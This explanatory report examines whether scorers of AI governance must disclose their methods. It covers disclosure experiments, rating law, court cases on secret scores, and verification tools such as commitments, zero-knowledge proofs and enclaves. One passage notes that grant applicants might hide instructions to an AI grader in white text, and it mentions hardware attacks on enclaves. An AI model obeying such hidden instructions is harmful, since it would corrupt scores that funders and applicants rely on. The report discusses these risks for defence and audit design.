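Explanations can also make people less alert. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two features of the flat or eight, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its prediction. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

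A short list of points like SCHUFA's helps people predict their own scores, which is what a rated organisation wants. Relying parties need to notice when a score is wrong, and the experiment suggests that a visible formula may not help them. However, its participants were members of the public with little at stake, and an insurer's analyst who checks companies for a living might make better use of a formula.

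Some explanations gain acceptance without containing any information. In a well-known experiment from 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of other people at a photocopier, with or without giving a reason:

| Reason given | Agreed, for 5 pages | Agreed, for 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

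In one study, an empty reason worked as well as a real one when people asked for a small favour. When the favour was larger, an empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The study measured whether people agreed to a request, which is not quite the same as trust. Still, a buyer who needs a rating only to complete a form may be content to hear that the method is "rigorous", while one about to insure a hospital should want a fuller explanation.

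### What users of ratings look for

Surveys suggest that investors and rated companies want similar things from sustainability ratings. SustainAbility, a consultancy now part of ERM, has surveyed both groups for its *Rate the Raters* series since 2010. Respondents value credible data, a sound and published method, and a focus on the issues that matter most to each company. Companies also complain about the time they spend answering raters' questions. Most respondents work with such ratings professionally, and their stated preferences may not match what investors do with their money.

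*Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) examines how investors responded when the research firm Morningstar began rating mutual funds on sustainability in March 2016, giving each fund from one to five globes. Over the following months, American funds with one globe lost more than $12 billion to withdrawals, while those with five globes attracted more than $24 billion. Morningstar also published the more detailed scores behind the globes, but investors largely ignored them. The study found no evidence that funds with five globes went on to perform better.

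If buyers of AI systems behave like these investors, most will look at the grade without reading the method. Disclosure can still protect them if a few specialists read the details and publicise the errors they find, as Thaddeus did. A scheme with few readers may not attract these specialists, so its published weights could go unchecked for years.

Publishing a conflict of interest may do even less to protect people. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar. They could see it only briefly and from a distance, but an adviser who had examined it closely suggested a value. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones:

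| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| From high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest led advisers to exaggerate more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses were higher than when they didn't know about the conflict. SaferAI's disclosure that it helped write G42's framework would therefore do little to protect readers without the published reasons for each score.

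### The missing test for AI scores

No published experiment appears to have tested how the amount disclosed about an AI safety or governance score affects trust in it. The closest evidence is about AI systems in general. In a 2023 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, three quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with safeguards such as independent checks and human oversight. The question covered several safeguards at once, and respondents did not judge a particular rating or its method. KPMG also sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

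Researchers could test the effect of disclosure directly and fairly cheaply. They could give insurance underwriters scorecards for invented companies and include some deliberate mistakes, such as a 3 for a company that has published nothing about its audit. One group would see only the grades, another would also get the assessors' reasons, and a third would get the evidence and weights as well. The researchers would then count how often each group relied on the sound scores and rejected the faulty ones. Asking underwriters only how much they trusted the scores would not show whether disclosure helped them tell sound scores from faulty ones, since a persuasive explanation could raise their trust in both equally.

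## What the law makes scoring bodies disclose

In the EU and the US, a credit rating agency must publish how it arrives at its ratings. A company that scores AI governance usually has no such duty, and the few laws that might apply to it require far less than disclosing every weight.

### Credit ratings

The EU has regulated credit rating agencies since 2009. Regulation 1060/2009 requires them to publish their methods, models and key assumptions, though its preamble says the disclosures should not reveal sensitive business information. An agency that wants to make a material change to a method must first publish the proposal, with its reasons, and invite comments for a month.

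In the US, rating agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their methods in enough detail for users to understand the process. SEC Rule 17g-7 also requires a form with each rating. The form gives the version of the method, the rating's limitations and the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong, with examples of their effect. A similar form for Northgate might show that its total would fall from 66.2 to 60.2, and its grade from B to C, if the outside review turned out not to have happened. Relying parties would then know how much the grade depends on the review, even if the owner kept every other weight secret.

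When a model plays a substantial part in rating structured debt, SEC Rule 17g-2 requires the credit rating agency to record why its final rating differed materially from the model's. SEC staff can therefore read the reasons for adjustments like those Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings, but investors have no right to see them.

Neither the SEC nor the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises credit rating agencies in the EU, may tell an agency what its method should be. They can act against an agency for ignoring its published method, but not for choosing poor weights. EU law requires agencies to test their methods against past experience, which is possible because borrowers' defaults can be recorded. AI governance schemes have no comparable record of outcomes.

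### Sustainability ratings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) takes much the same approach to ESG ratings. It took effect on 2 July 2026 and puts providers under ESMA's supervision. Existing providers had until 2 August to notify ESMA that they wanted to stay in the market, and until early November to apply for authorisation. Small providers could register under lighter rules instead.

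The regulation requires a provider that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one rating to publish the weight of each score and explain how it chose the weights. The provider must also tell the public which governance topics the rating covers, but only users of the rating and rated companies are entitled to the main indicators and the "weighting method", a phrase that leaves open whether they get a weight for each indicator.

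The more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026) do not settle this, because their articles add nothing on weights. The regulation does require providers to publish what each grade means, what changed in the latest version of the method, and how much of their revenue comes from rated companies and how much from subscribers. According to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026), the EU published these rules on 28 July as Regulation 2026/871 and applied them from 2 July.

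Providers don't have to disclose anything that qualifies as a trade secret. This exemption presumably can't cover the three top-level weights, since the duty to publish them would then be meaningless. It could well cover the weights of individual indicators, or the thresholds used to turn a company's staff turnover into a score. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six ESG agencies and found that measurement was the main source of disagreement, so the exemption may protect the part of the method that readers most need in order to understand why two ratings differ.

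ESMA has better access to information. It can demand what it needs for supervision, and providers must keep records for at least five years in a form that lets someone replicate and fully understand a rating. Small providers under the lighter rules are exempt from this record-keeping for up to three years, but they must still make the disclosures to the public and to users.

Rated companies get at least two full working days' notice before their first rating, and free access on request to the data behind it. They can correct factual errors but have no say over the method. They can also complain that the provider misapplied its method or that the rating doesn't represent them, and someone who took no part in the rating must investigate. The provider must tell users and rated companies how it revises historical data, and must explain any rating change caused by a change of method. Both disclosures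 would have helped Refinitiv's customers when it rewrote its old scores.

| | Credit ratings, EU | Credit ratings, US | ESG ratings, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Methods, models and key assumptions; proposed changes; errors that affect ratings | Description of methods; material changes; significant errors; default statistics | Overview of the method; topics covered; top-level weights in a combined rating |
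| Users or rated organisations | Advance notice to the rated company of its rating and the main reasons | The form about assumptions and limitations, for everyone who can see the rating | Main indicators and weighting method; the rated company's data |
| Regulator | Internal records | Internal records, including reasons for departing from a model | Records that allow replication |
| May stay secret | Sensitive business information in models | Detail beyond what users need to understand the process | Trade secrets |

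### An explanation for a refused phone contract

The EU's rules for credit rating agencies exclude consumer credit scores, so people who want to know why they scored badly rely on data protection law. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

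An expert for the Viennese court thought the woman who had been scored needed the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert thought, the company would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), holding that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company used to turn their data into a result. A complex formula alone isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The company might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score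 it sent CK differed from the one that led to her being refused a contract.

An explanation of this kind can reveal a scheme's weights. Suppose the scheme's owner tells Northgate that one more rung on the audit scale, worth 25 points on that criterion, would have raised its total by 3 points. Northgate can divide 3 by 25 and find that the audit has a weight of 12%. If the total is a weighted sum, anyone who learns the effect of changing each answer can calculate all the weights. Explanations of a more complicated model would reveal less, since the effect of one answer could depend on the others.

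The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

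Only people have this right, so a company such as Northgate can't use it. It covers only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that seriously affect the person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA's new points table goes further than the Austrian ruling requires.

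### Houston's teachers

American courts have had to deal with secret scores without a general right to an explanation to rely on. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of error. Teachers with a result below −2 were placed in the lowest of five bands. For two years, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

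The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores an official reason not to renew a contract. SAS kept its code and much of the underlying data secret, even from the district, which never audited the scores. An expert for the teachers saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

The teachers' union and several of its members sued, arguing that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled them to check a score that could end their careers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let this claim go ahead, relying on a 1982 decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The court reasoned that the teachers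 needed more than a general description of EVAAS, just as the controllers had needed more than a general description of the laboratory's methods.

Each teacher's score also depended on the other teachers' scores. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would require paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change all the other scores. So a teacher could confirm every fact about her own pupils and still not know whether her score was right.

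The court treated whether EVAAS measured good teaching as a separate question. The teachers lost on that question because the constitution lets a government use an imprecise tool as long as it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. In the terms of Northgate's scheme, due process entitled the teachers to something close to recomputation, but not to a valid score.

The court let SAS keep its secrets because it thought the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy, which left the district free to find a method that teachers could check. The case never reached a final judgment. The district settled in October 2017, agreeing to stop using EVAAS and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports. The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able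 to meet the court's standard.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

A year before the Houston ruling, Eric Loomis lost a similar argument. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the judge included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the tool's weights as a trade secret.

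In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and that the judge had seen no information that Loomis hadn't. The judge had other grounds for the sentence and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

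The Wisconsin Supreme Court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They can't use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Every report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about four things:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the calculation secret.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
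- Some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings give a judge good reasons for doubt but no way to tell how much to discount a particular score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk for some groups still doesn't know whether an 8 should have been a 7 or a 4. The people guessing the value of coins in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's experiment had a similar problem when their advisers disclosed conflicts of interest.

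### Why the outcomes differ

Much of the difference comes from the law each court applied. Legislation gave CK a right to an explanation, whether or not her score was correct. Loomis and the teachers had to show that a public body had treated them unfairly, which depended on what the body did with the score. Houston had made a low score a reason to dismiss a teacher, and the court didn't believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard it. In Wisconsin, the score was officially one factor among several.

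The Wisconsin court's other argument, that Loomis could check his answers, is weaker. Northgate might confirm that its assessor had correctly recorded a 2 for the audit and still not know whether the total should be 66.2 or 68.2. The Houston court required that the total be checkable too. If the Wisconsin court had applied the same standard, the 21 answers would not have been enough, and the case would have depended entirely on how much the judge relied on the score, which is hard to establish afterwards. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and only later described the score as corroboration.

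### What certifiers must make available

A certifier decides whether an organisation or product meets a standard, so it usually has no weights to publish. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, requires them to explain on request how they evaluate applicants, their rules for granting and withdrawing certificates, how they earn money, and how to complain or appeal. They must also tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid.

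ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, such as those that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and adds requirements such as auditors' knowledge of AI. The general standard requires certifiers to publish their audit process, complaints procedure and impartiality policy, and to tell anyone who asks what a particular client's certificate covers.

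Neither route gives a relying party the audit report. A customer can find out, for example, that a supplier's certificate covers only its customer service chatbot, but not how many problems the auditors found or how the supplier fixed them. The auditors' files go to the client, and to the national accreditation body when it checks the certifier's work. These standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and a company that sells scores without certifying anyone can ignore them.

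### Which rules reach an AI governance score

The EU's ESG regulation comes closest. The European Union defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score on environmental, social, human rights or governance factors that uses an established method and a defined ranking system, whatever its owner calls it. The preamble includes ratings of a single factor or part of one. A score for how well a company's board oversees AI, or how well the company prevents discrimination by its software, could fit that definition. Nobody appears to have tested this before ESMA or a court. If the definition does extend to AI governance, the exemptions still leave most schemes outside:

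| Scheme | Likely position under the ESG regulation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AIQ Score | Possibly covered if AIQA distributes it by contract to investors or companies in the EU | It rates companies in fixed bands, partly for investors |
| VectorIQ | Uncertain, even with clients in the EU | The regulation exempts private ratings, but the score can also go to insurers |
| SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's index | Outside | Non-profits publish them free of charge and for non-commercial purposes |
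| Artificial Analysis's index | Probably outside | It scores models, while the regulation covers ratings of organisations and financial products |
| HITRUST's AI certification | Probably outside | The regulation exempts ratings made only for certification and not for financial decisions |

Even a scheme covered by the regulation could keep many of its weights unpublished. The duty to publish numerical weights applies to ratings that combine environmental, social and governance factors, and an AI governance score might count as governance alone. AIQA already publishes the weights of its five dimensions, which is more than this rule would require. The ban on selling consultancy might affect scoring firms more, since a provider couldn't use the same legal entity to rate companies and advise them.

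The EU's AI Act places duties on those who develop and use AI systems, and on the bodies that officially check some high-risk systems. Publishing a score doesn't put a company in any of these groups. Developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose models commit to bringing in independent evaluators for the riskiest models in many cases, but the developers themselves must report the results to the EU's AI Office.

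Britain has relied on voluntary measures. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, with plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information assessors need. None of this obliges an assessor to publish its criteria. Britain will also regulate ESG ratings, but only from June 2028.

In the US, the SEC's rules apply to assessments of creditworthiness, so they don't cover an AI governance score unless it claims to measure creditworthiness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they use outside assessors. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. The assessors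 have no such duty. A scheme owner could adopt the same practice voluntarily, so that readers at least knew which parts of the method were missing.

New York City has gone further with bias audits of hiring tools. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must publish a summary of an independent audit each year, and the city's rules fix the main formula, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. This duty also falls on the tool's user, not the auditor. Compliance seems to have been poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits at only 18. Employers can decide whether their tools fall under the law, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken it.

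An American company that scores other American companies for private insurers therefore has no duty under any of these rules to publish its criteria, weights or evidence, but it still can't mislead people about them. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had sold higher rankings while presenting them as objective. The law behind those charges prohibits a scorer from falsely claiming to be independent, but doesn't require it to explain a truthful claim.

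Public buyers in the EU face stricter rules than private ones. Directive 2014/24/EU normally makes them state in advance how much each criterion counts in choosing between bids. They can demand a particular label as proof of quality only if its criteria are objectively verifiable, relate to the purchase, and were set through an open process, and if any interested company can apply for it. A certificate that depends on 250 private data points would have trouble meeting these conditions. As in Houston, the certificate's owner could keep its secrets, but the public body might have to choose another method.

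None of these laws help Northgate if a private insurer turns it away over a secret C grade. Data protection law gives rights only to people, not companies, due process binds only governments, and the insurer can buy whatever scores it likes. Northgate's best chance is to negotiate a contract that includes the criteria, the reasons for each mark and a right of appeal before the assessment, while the scheme owner still wants its fee.

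## How a secret method can be checked

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether Northgate's B is sound, but the scheme's owner won't publish the weights. The owner can let someone else check the weights, seal them so that it can't change them unnoticed, prove that it used them, or publish other parts of the method. These arrangements differ mainly in whom the insurer has to trust instead of the owner.

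### Confidential review

In a confidential review, the method's owner gives an independent statistician the data, the weights and the scoring software under a confidentiality agreement. The statistician recalculates every total, tries other reasonable weights, and publishes a report on how much the scores and ranks change. People who rely on the scores can see the report but not the weights.

Suppose the statistician lets each of the three group weights rise or fall by up to a quarter, then rescales them to add up to 1. Northgate's total ranges from 64.75 to 67.65, so it keeps its B under nearly all combinations of weights. Eastmoor's ranges from 57.5 to 74.8. The insurer learns that Eastmoor's 67.0 depends far more on the weights than Northgate's 66.2, although both companies are rated B.

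The closest working model is the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The European Commission credits it with more than 100 statistical audits of indices, including Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. It also supplies the confidence intervals in the *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), a country ranking by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. In its audit of that ranking, the Joint Research Centre (2025) varied the estimates for missing data, the weights and the aggregation formula, and found every published rank inside its 90% interval. Such a result is reassuring only if the intervals are narrow. China's rank of 42 in the Global Index on Responsible AI also lies inside its interval, but that interval runs from 40 to 72.

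WIPO publishes its method, so outsiders can check the auditor's work. Nobody outside can repeat a confidential review, so its report has to contain more detail. It should give at least:

- who the reviewer is, who paid, and what other work the reviewer has done for the owner
- the version of the method and the scores that the review covers
- what the reviewer received and what the owner held back
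- how many totals the reviewer recalculated, and how many differed from the published ones
- how the method handles missing data and outliers, which the Joint Research Centre checked in an index for the UN's telecommunications agency
- which weights and formulas the reviewer tried
- a rank interval for every rated organisation, with the best and worst results
- how much each group of criteria influences the ranking
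- how often other assessors agreed with the original scores on a sample of cases
- any changes that the reviewer asked for and the owner refused

A review can be meaningless, depending on what the owner withholds. The teachers' expert in Houston saw much of the code behind EVAAS and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

### Frozen versions and delayed publication

A review covers one version of a method, and the owner may change the weights a month later. To make clear which version was reviewed, the owner can number and date each one, keep a copy that can't be altered, and log every change with a reason. The owner also has to keep the evidence, since web pages change. Prabhakar and colleagues do this for national AI policies by recording a cutoff date, the documents they included and the evidence they couldn't find.

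The owner, or a reviewer with access to the archive, can then rescore old cases. Scoring last year's evidence with last year's version of the method should give last year's total. If it doesn't, the archive is incomplete or someone has altered the score. But the test may fail for an innocent reason if a language model did the scoring and its developer has since withdrawn it.

Scoring the same evidence under the new version shows the effect of the change in method. If the owner raises the weight of governance from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers that of risk assessment from 0.5 to 0.4, Northgate's score drops from 66.2 to 64.8 and its grade from B to C, although nothing at the company has changed. An owner that publishes both totals can spare its clients the confusion of the SCHUFA customers whose ratings fell overnight.

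Outsiders still see only version numbers and the log, but they can check more if the owner publishes weights and test items after retiring them. Anyone with the criterion scores can then recompute the old totals, and researchers can look for badly worded prompts. This arrangement suits test items better than weights. A developer gains little from training a model on prompts that the tester no longer uses, but weights often change little from one version to the next, so last year's reveal most of this year's.

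Delay disadvantages anyone harmed by a faulty score. If an insurer turns Northgate away in 2026 because of an arithmetic error, the company gains little from discovering the error in 2028. Outsiders also need some assurance that the weights the owner releases are the ones it used, and not a more sensible set written afterwards.

### Sealing the weights

A cryptographic commitment provides part of that assurance. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one. The owner hashes its weights before the assessment begins and publishes the resulting string. When it later reveals the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published string.

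Hashing the weights alone would not keep them secret. If a scheme has three groups with weights in multiples of 5%, there are only 171 possible lists. A curious client could hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matched. Finer weights don't help much:

| Weights | Possible lists |
|---|---|
| 3, in steps of 5% | 171 |
| 5, in steps of 5% | 3,876 |
| 5, in steps of 1% | 3,764,376 |
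| 12, in steps of 1% | About 126 trillion |

A graphics card that tries ten billion lists a second would get through the last row in about three and a half hours. The owner therefore adds a long random value r and publishes

c = H(r, w₁, w₂, w₃).

If r has 128 binary digits, each list of weights has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes, far too many to try. The owner keeps r secret until revealing it together with the weights.

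A commitment shows that the owner fixed its weights before it saw the scores. SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, could have used one to show that it hadn't picked weights to suit G42. But an owner could seal several sets of weights and later open whichever is convenient, so it should publish one commitment per edition, somewhere with a reliable date. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a proposal for auditing government access to encrypted data, uses a public record where nobody can back-date entries. The owner could also refuse to open the commitment, so its contracts should treat a refusal as a failed check.

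The same technique can protect random checks, such as the choice of ten incident reports out of Northgate's 200. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for bank supervision. The bank first commits to its full set of records, so that it can't remove the bad ones. A public source of random numbers then determines which records the bank must use in the test. The examiner learns the result but never sees the records. The date of the draw must be fixed in advance, because an examiner who wanted to help the bank could otherwise wait for a convenient number. Uddin and colleagues haven't yet built this part of their system.

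### Proving that every score used the sealed weights

An owner could seal one set of weights and score Northgate with another. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Joshua Kroll and colleagues use "procedural regularity" to mean that a rule is announced in advance and applied consistently to every case. They argue that an organisation can show it has done this while keeping parts of the rule secret.

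One way is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. With weights in whole percentages, the owner has to show that it knows values satisfying three equations:

72w₁ + 64w₂ + 58w₃ = 6,620

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 100

H(r, w₁, w₂, w₃) = c

The owner's software turns these equations into a test with random challenges. Someone without the right values would almost certainly fail it, and the answers reveal nothing further about the weights. Northgate knows its three group scores and its total of 66.2, so it can check that the owner used the sealed weights. The owner can also commit to the group scores, so that an insurer can check the total without seeing them.

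Such a proof takes very little computation for a weighted sum. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proof for a regression with about 30 parameters took 0.1 seconds to produce and 0.01 seconds to check. That regression is roughly the same calculation as a score with 30 criteria. Including the hash adds some work, but the computation required is no reason for an owner to refuse.

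The proof can't hide anything that can be calculated from the published numbers. *A Study on Privacy-Preserving Scholarship Evaluation* (2025) covers the reverse of Northgate's situation, with public weights and private scores. In its proof, each student's score is secret but the weight and the weighted score are public, so anyone can divide the weighted score by the weight to get the score. Similarly, if Northgate and Eastmoor compare their group scores and totals, they can solve for the three weights. A scheme with 250 weights is safer, because 249 clients would have to cooperate.

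A valid proof can also rest on bad data. Uddin and colleagues tested a simple credit model on 32,768 American mortgage applications and proved how far its approval rates differed between white and nonwhite applicants. Each batch of 1,024 took under four seconds, and the result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true figure. But a placeholder code in the records had at first distorted the statistic, and the researchers had to find and fix it themselves. In Northgate's case, a proof would show that the owner multiplied the audit score by its sealed weight, but not that the audit took place or that 12% is a sensible weight.

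Proofs take much longer when a language model does the scoring or is itself under test. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system needed 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model had produced in less than a tenth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one system that takes about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a newer commercial system that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion.

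These figures come from different hardware and security settings, but the difference in speed matters in practice. Suppose a safety test has 12,000 prompts, and each prompt and its answer total 500 tokens. At 0.39 seconds per token, proving the whole test would take 27 days on one graphics processor. At 53 tokens per second, it would take about 31 hours.

### Running the assessment in secure hardware

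Secure hardware offers a faster check for large models. Some processors can set aside an encrypted area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's operator can't read. The processor also signs a hash of the software running inside the enclave, with a key certified by the manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can compare this hash with that of the approved software.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to check a funding agency that scores applications with a language model and a secret rubric. Before the competition, the agency publishes hashes of the model, the rubric and the instructions. Each application then gets a signed, timestamped record that links the original file, the version the model read, the rubric and the scores. The applicant sees the scores, and an appeals body can check the record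 without seeing the rubric.

Northgate would then know that the owner had used the announced rubric, hadn't left out any of its documents, and hadn't altered the result. Bicakci stresses that this would not show that the rubric is valid or the model unbiased. Applicants might also hide instructions to the model in their files, for instance in white text, so the system removes suspicious passages and logs them. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, because otherwise the agency would decide what counts as the right configuration.

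Enclaves can also keep a tester's prompts and a developer's model secret from each other. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), both sides send encrypted files to an enclave, which publishes only a signed overall result. Users can later check that they are dealing with the model that earned it. The prototype tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

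| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is the ratio between the second and third rows. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, which newer hardware avoids. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of secure graphics processors below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

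*Double Blind Evals*, published by Trask, Messing and colleagues in November 2026, described the first use of this approach with a company's proprietary model and another organisation's private benchmark. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. The setup was meant to keep the prompts hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI.

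In principle, each side could inspect the other's code, and software would check that any redacted parts used only basic functions that can't send data out. But Gemini relied on some proprietary components that would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI had to accept code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Google's services also verified the hardware's signature. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

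Physical access is another weakness. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys. An attacker with stolen signing keys can make an unprotected machine look secure. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD treats physical attacks as out of scope and plans no fix. The party with the most to gain from cheating should therefore not have physical control of the machine. In the AILuminate test, Google supplied both the model and the cloud.

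Uddin and colleagues see the choice between secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as a matter of policy, because hardware is faster but requires trusting its manufacturer. The choice is easier for a weighted governance score, since a zero-knowledge proof of one takes about a second or less. Hardware makes more sense when a large model does the scoring, but neither method can show how a human assessor arrived at a given score.

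### Opening part of the method

An owner can also publish the criteria and scoring guidance while keeping its software, interview scripts or test items private, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts. Everyone then knows what the score covers, and Northgate can estimate its own result. But outsiders can't check how the private tools turn evidence into points. If the software scores Northgate's documents as a 2, the company can argue that the guidance supports a 3 but can't find where the software went wrong.

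The assessor could also show each rated organisation the whole method, its own evidence and the reasons for every score, under a confidentiality agreement. Northgate can then recompute its total and appeal. The insurer can't, so it has to rely on Northgate to complain. That works when a score is too low, but no company has much reason to report that its own score is too high. Clients also learn how to raise their scores with little effort, while the researchers who might notice the problem can't see any of this material.

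The owner can instead publish the criterion scores and let users choose the weights, as the OECD's Better Life Index does. Its visitors rate the importance of topics such as housing and health, and the site reorders countries to match. This leaves no secret formula to check, and a company that wants to do well with every user has to improve on every criterion. For people who don't want to choose weights, the owner can report the weight at which two companies swap places, which gives a buyer more information than a ranking. For example, Northgate beats Eastmoor whenever governance counts for more than about 31% of the total, if risk assessment and transparency keep their relative weights.

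### Who checks the reviewer, and who pays

Under all these arrangements, people still have to judge some questions for themselves, such as whether the criteria make sense. Uddin and colleagues argue that the most common failure in supervising banks' models may be that a nominally independent reviewer signs off without looking closely. Cryptography can prove that a separate person signed, and when, but it can't prove that they read the file.

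Long relationships can weaken a reviewer's independence too. WIPO's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index* (2024) was the centre's fourteenth in a row. WIPO's *The Global Innovation Index 2018* (2018) records that the centre had assessed an earlier draft of that year's model and suggested adjustments. This probably improved the index, but it also meant the auditor was partly judging its own advice. Others can catch what the auditor misses when the method is public, but a secret method lacks that check, so its owner should change reviewers every few years.

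Payment may matter even more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

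Scheme owners could copy most of this. Each client might pay a levy into a fund run by insurers or another independent body, which would choose the reviewer. If a review costs $40,000 and the scheme has 100 clients, each pays $400, or 1.6% of the price of a $25,000 assessment. The fund could also test the reviewer by planting errors in the file. If it plants five, a reviewer who secretly checks only half the totals has about a 3% chance of finding them all. A supervisor that already has legal access to a scheme's records could repeat part of the review itself.

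The table compares the arrangements as used alone, though many work better together. For example, an owner could seal its weights, prove that it used them to calculate each total, and pay into a fund for a yearly review of whether the weights make sense.

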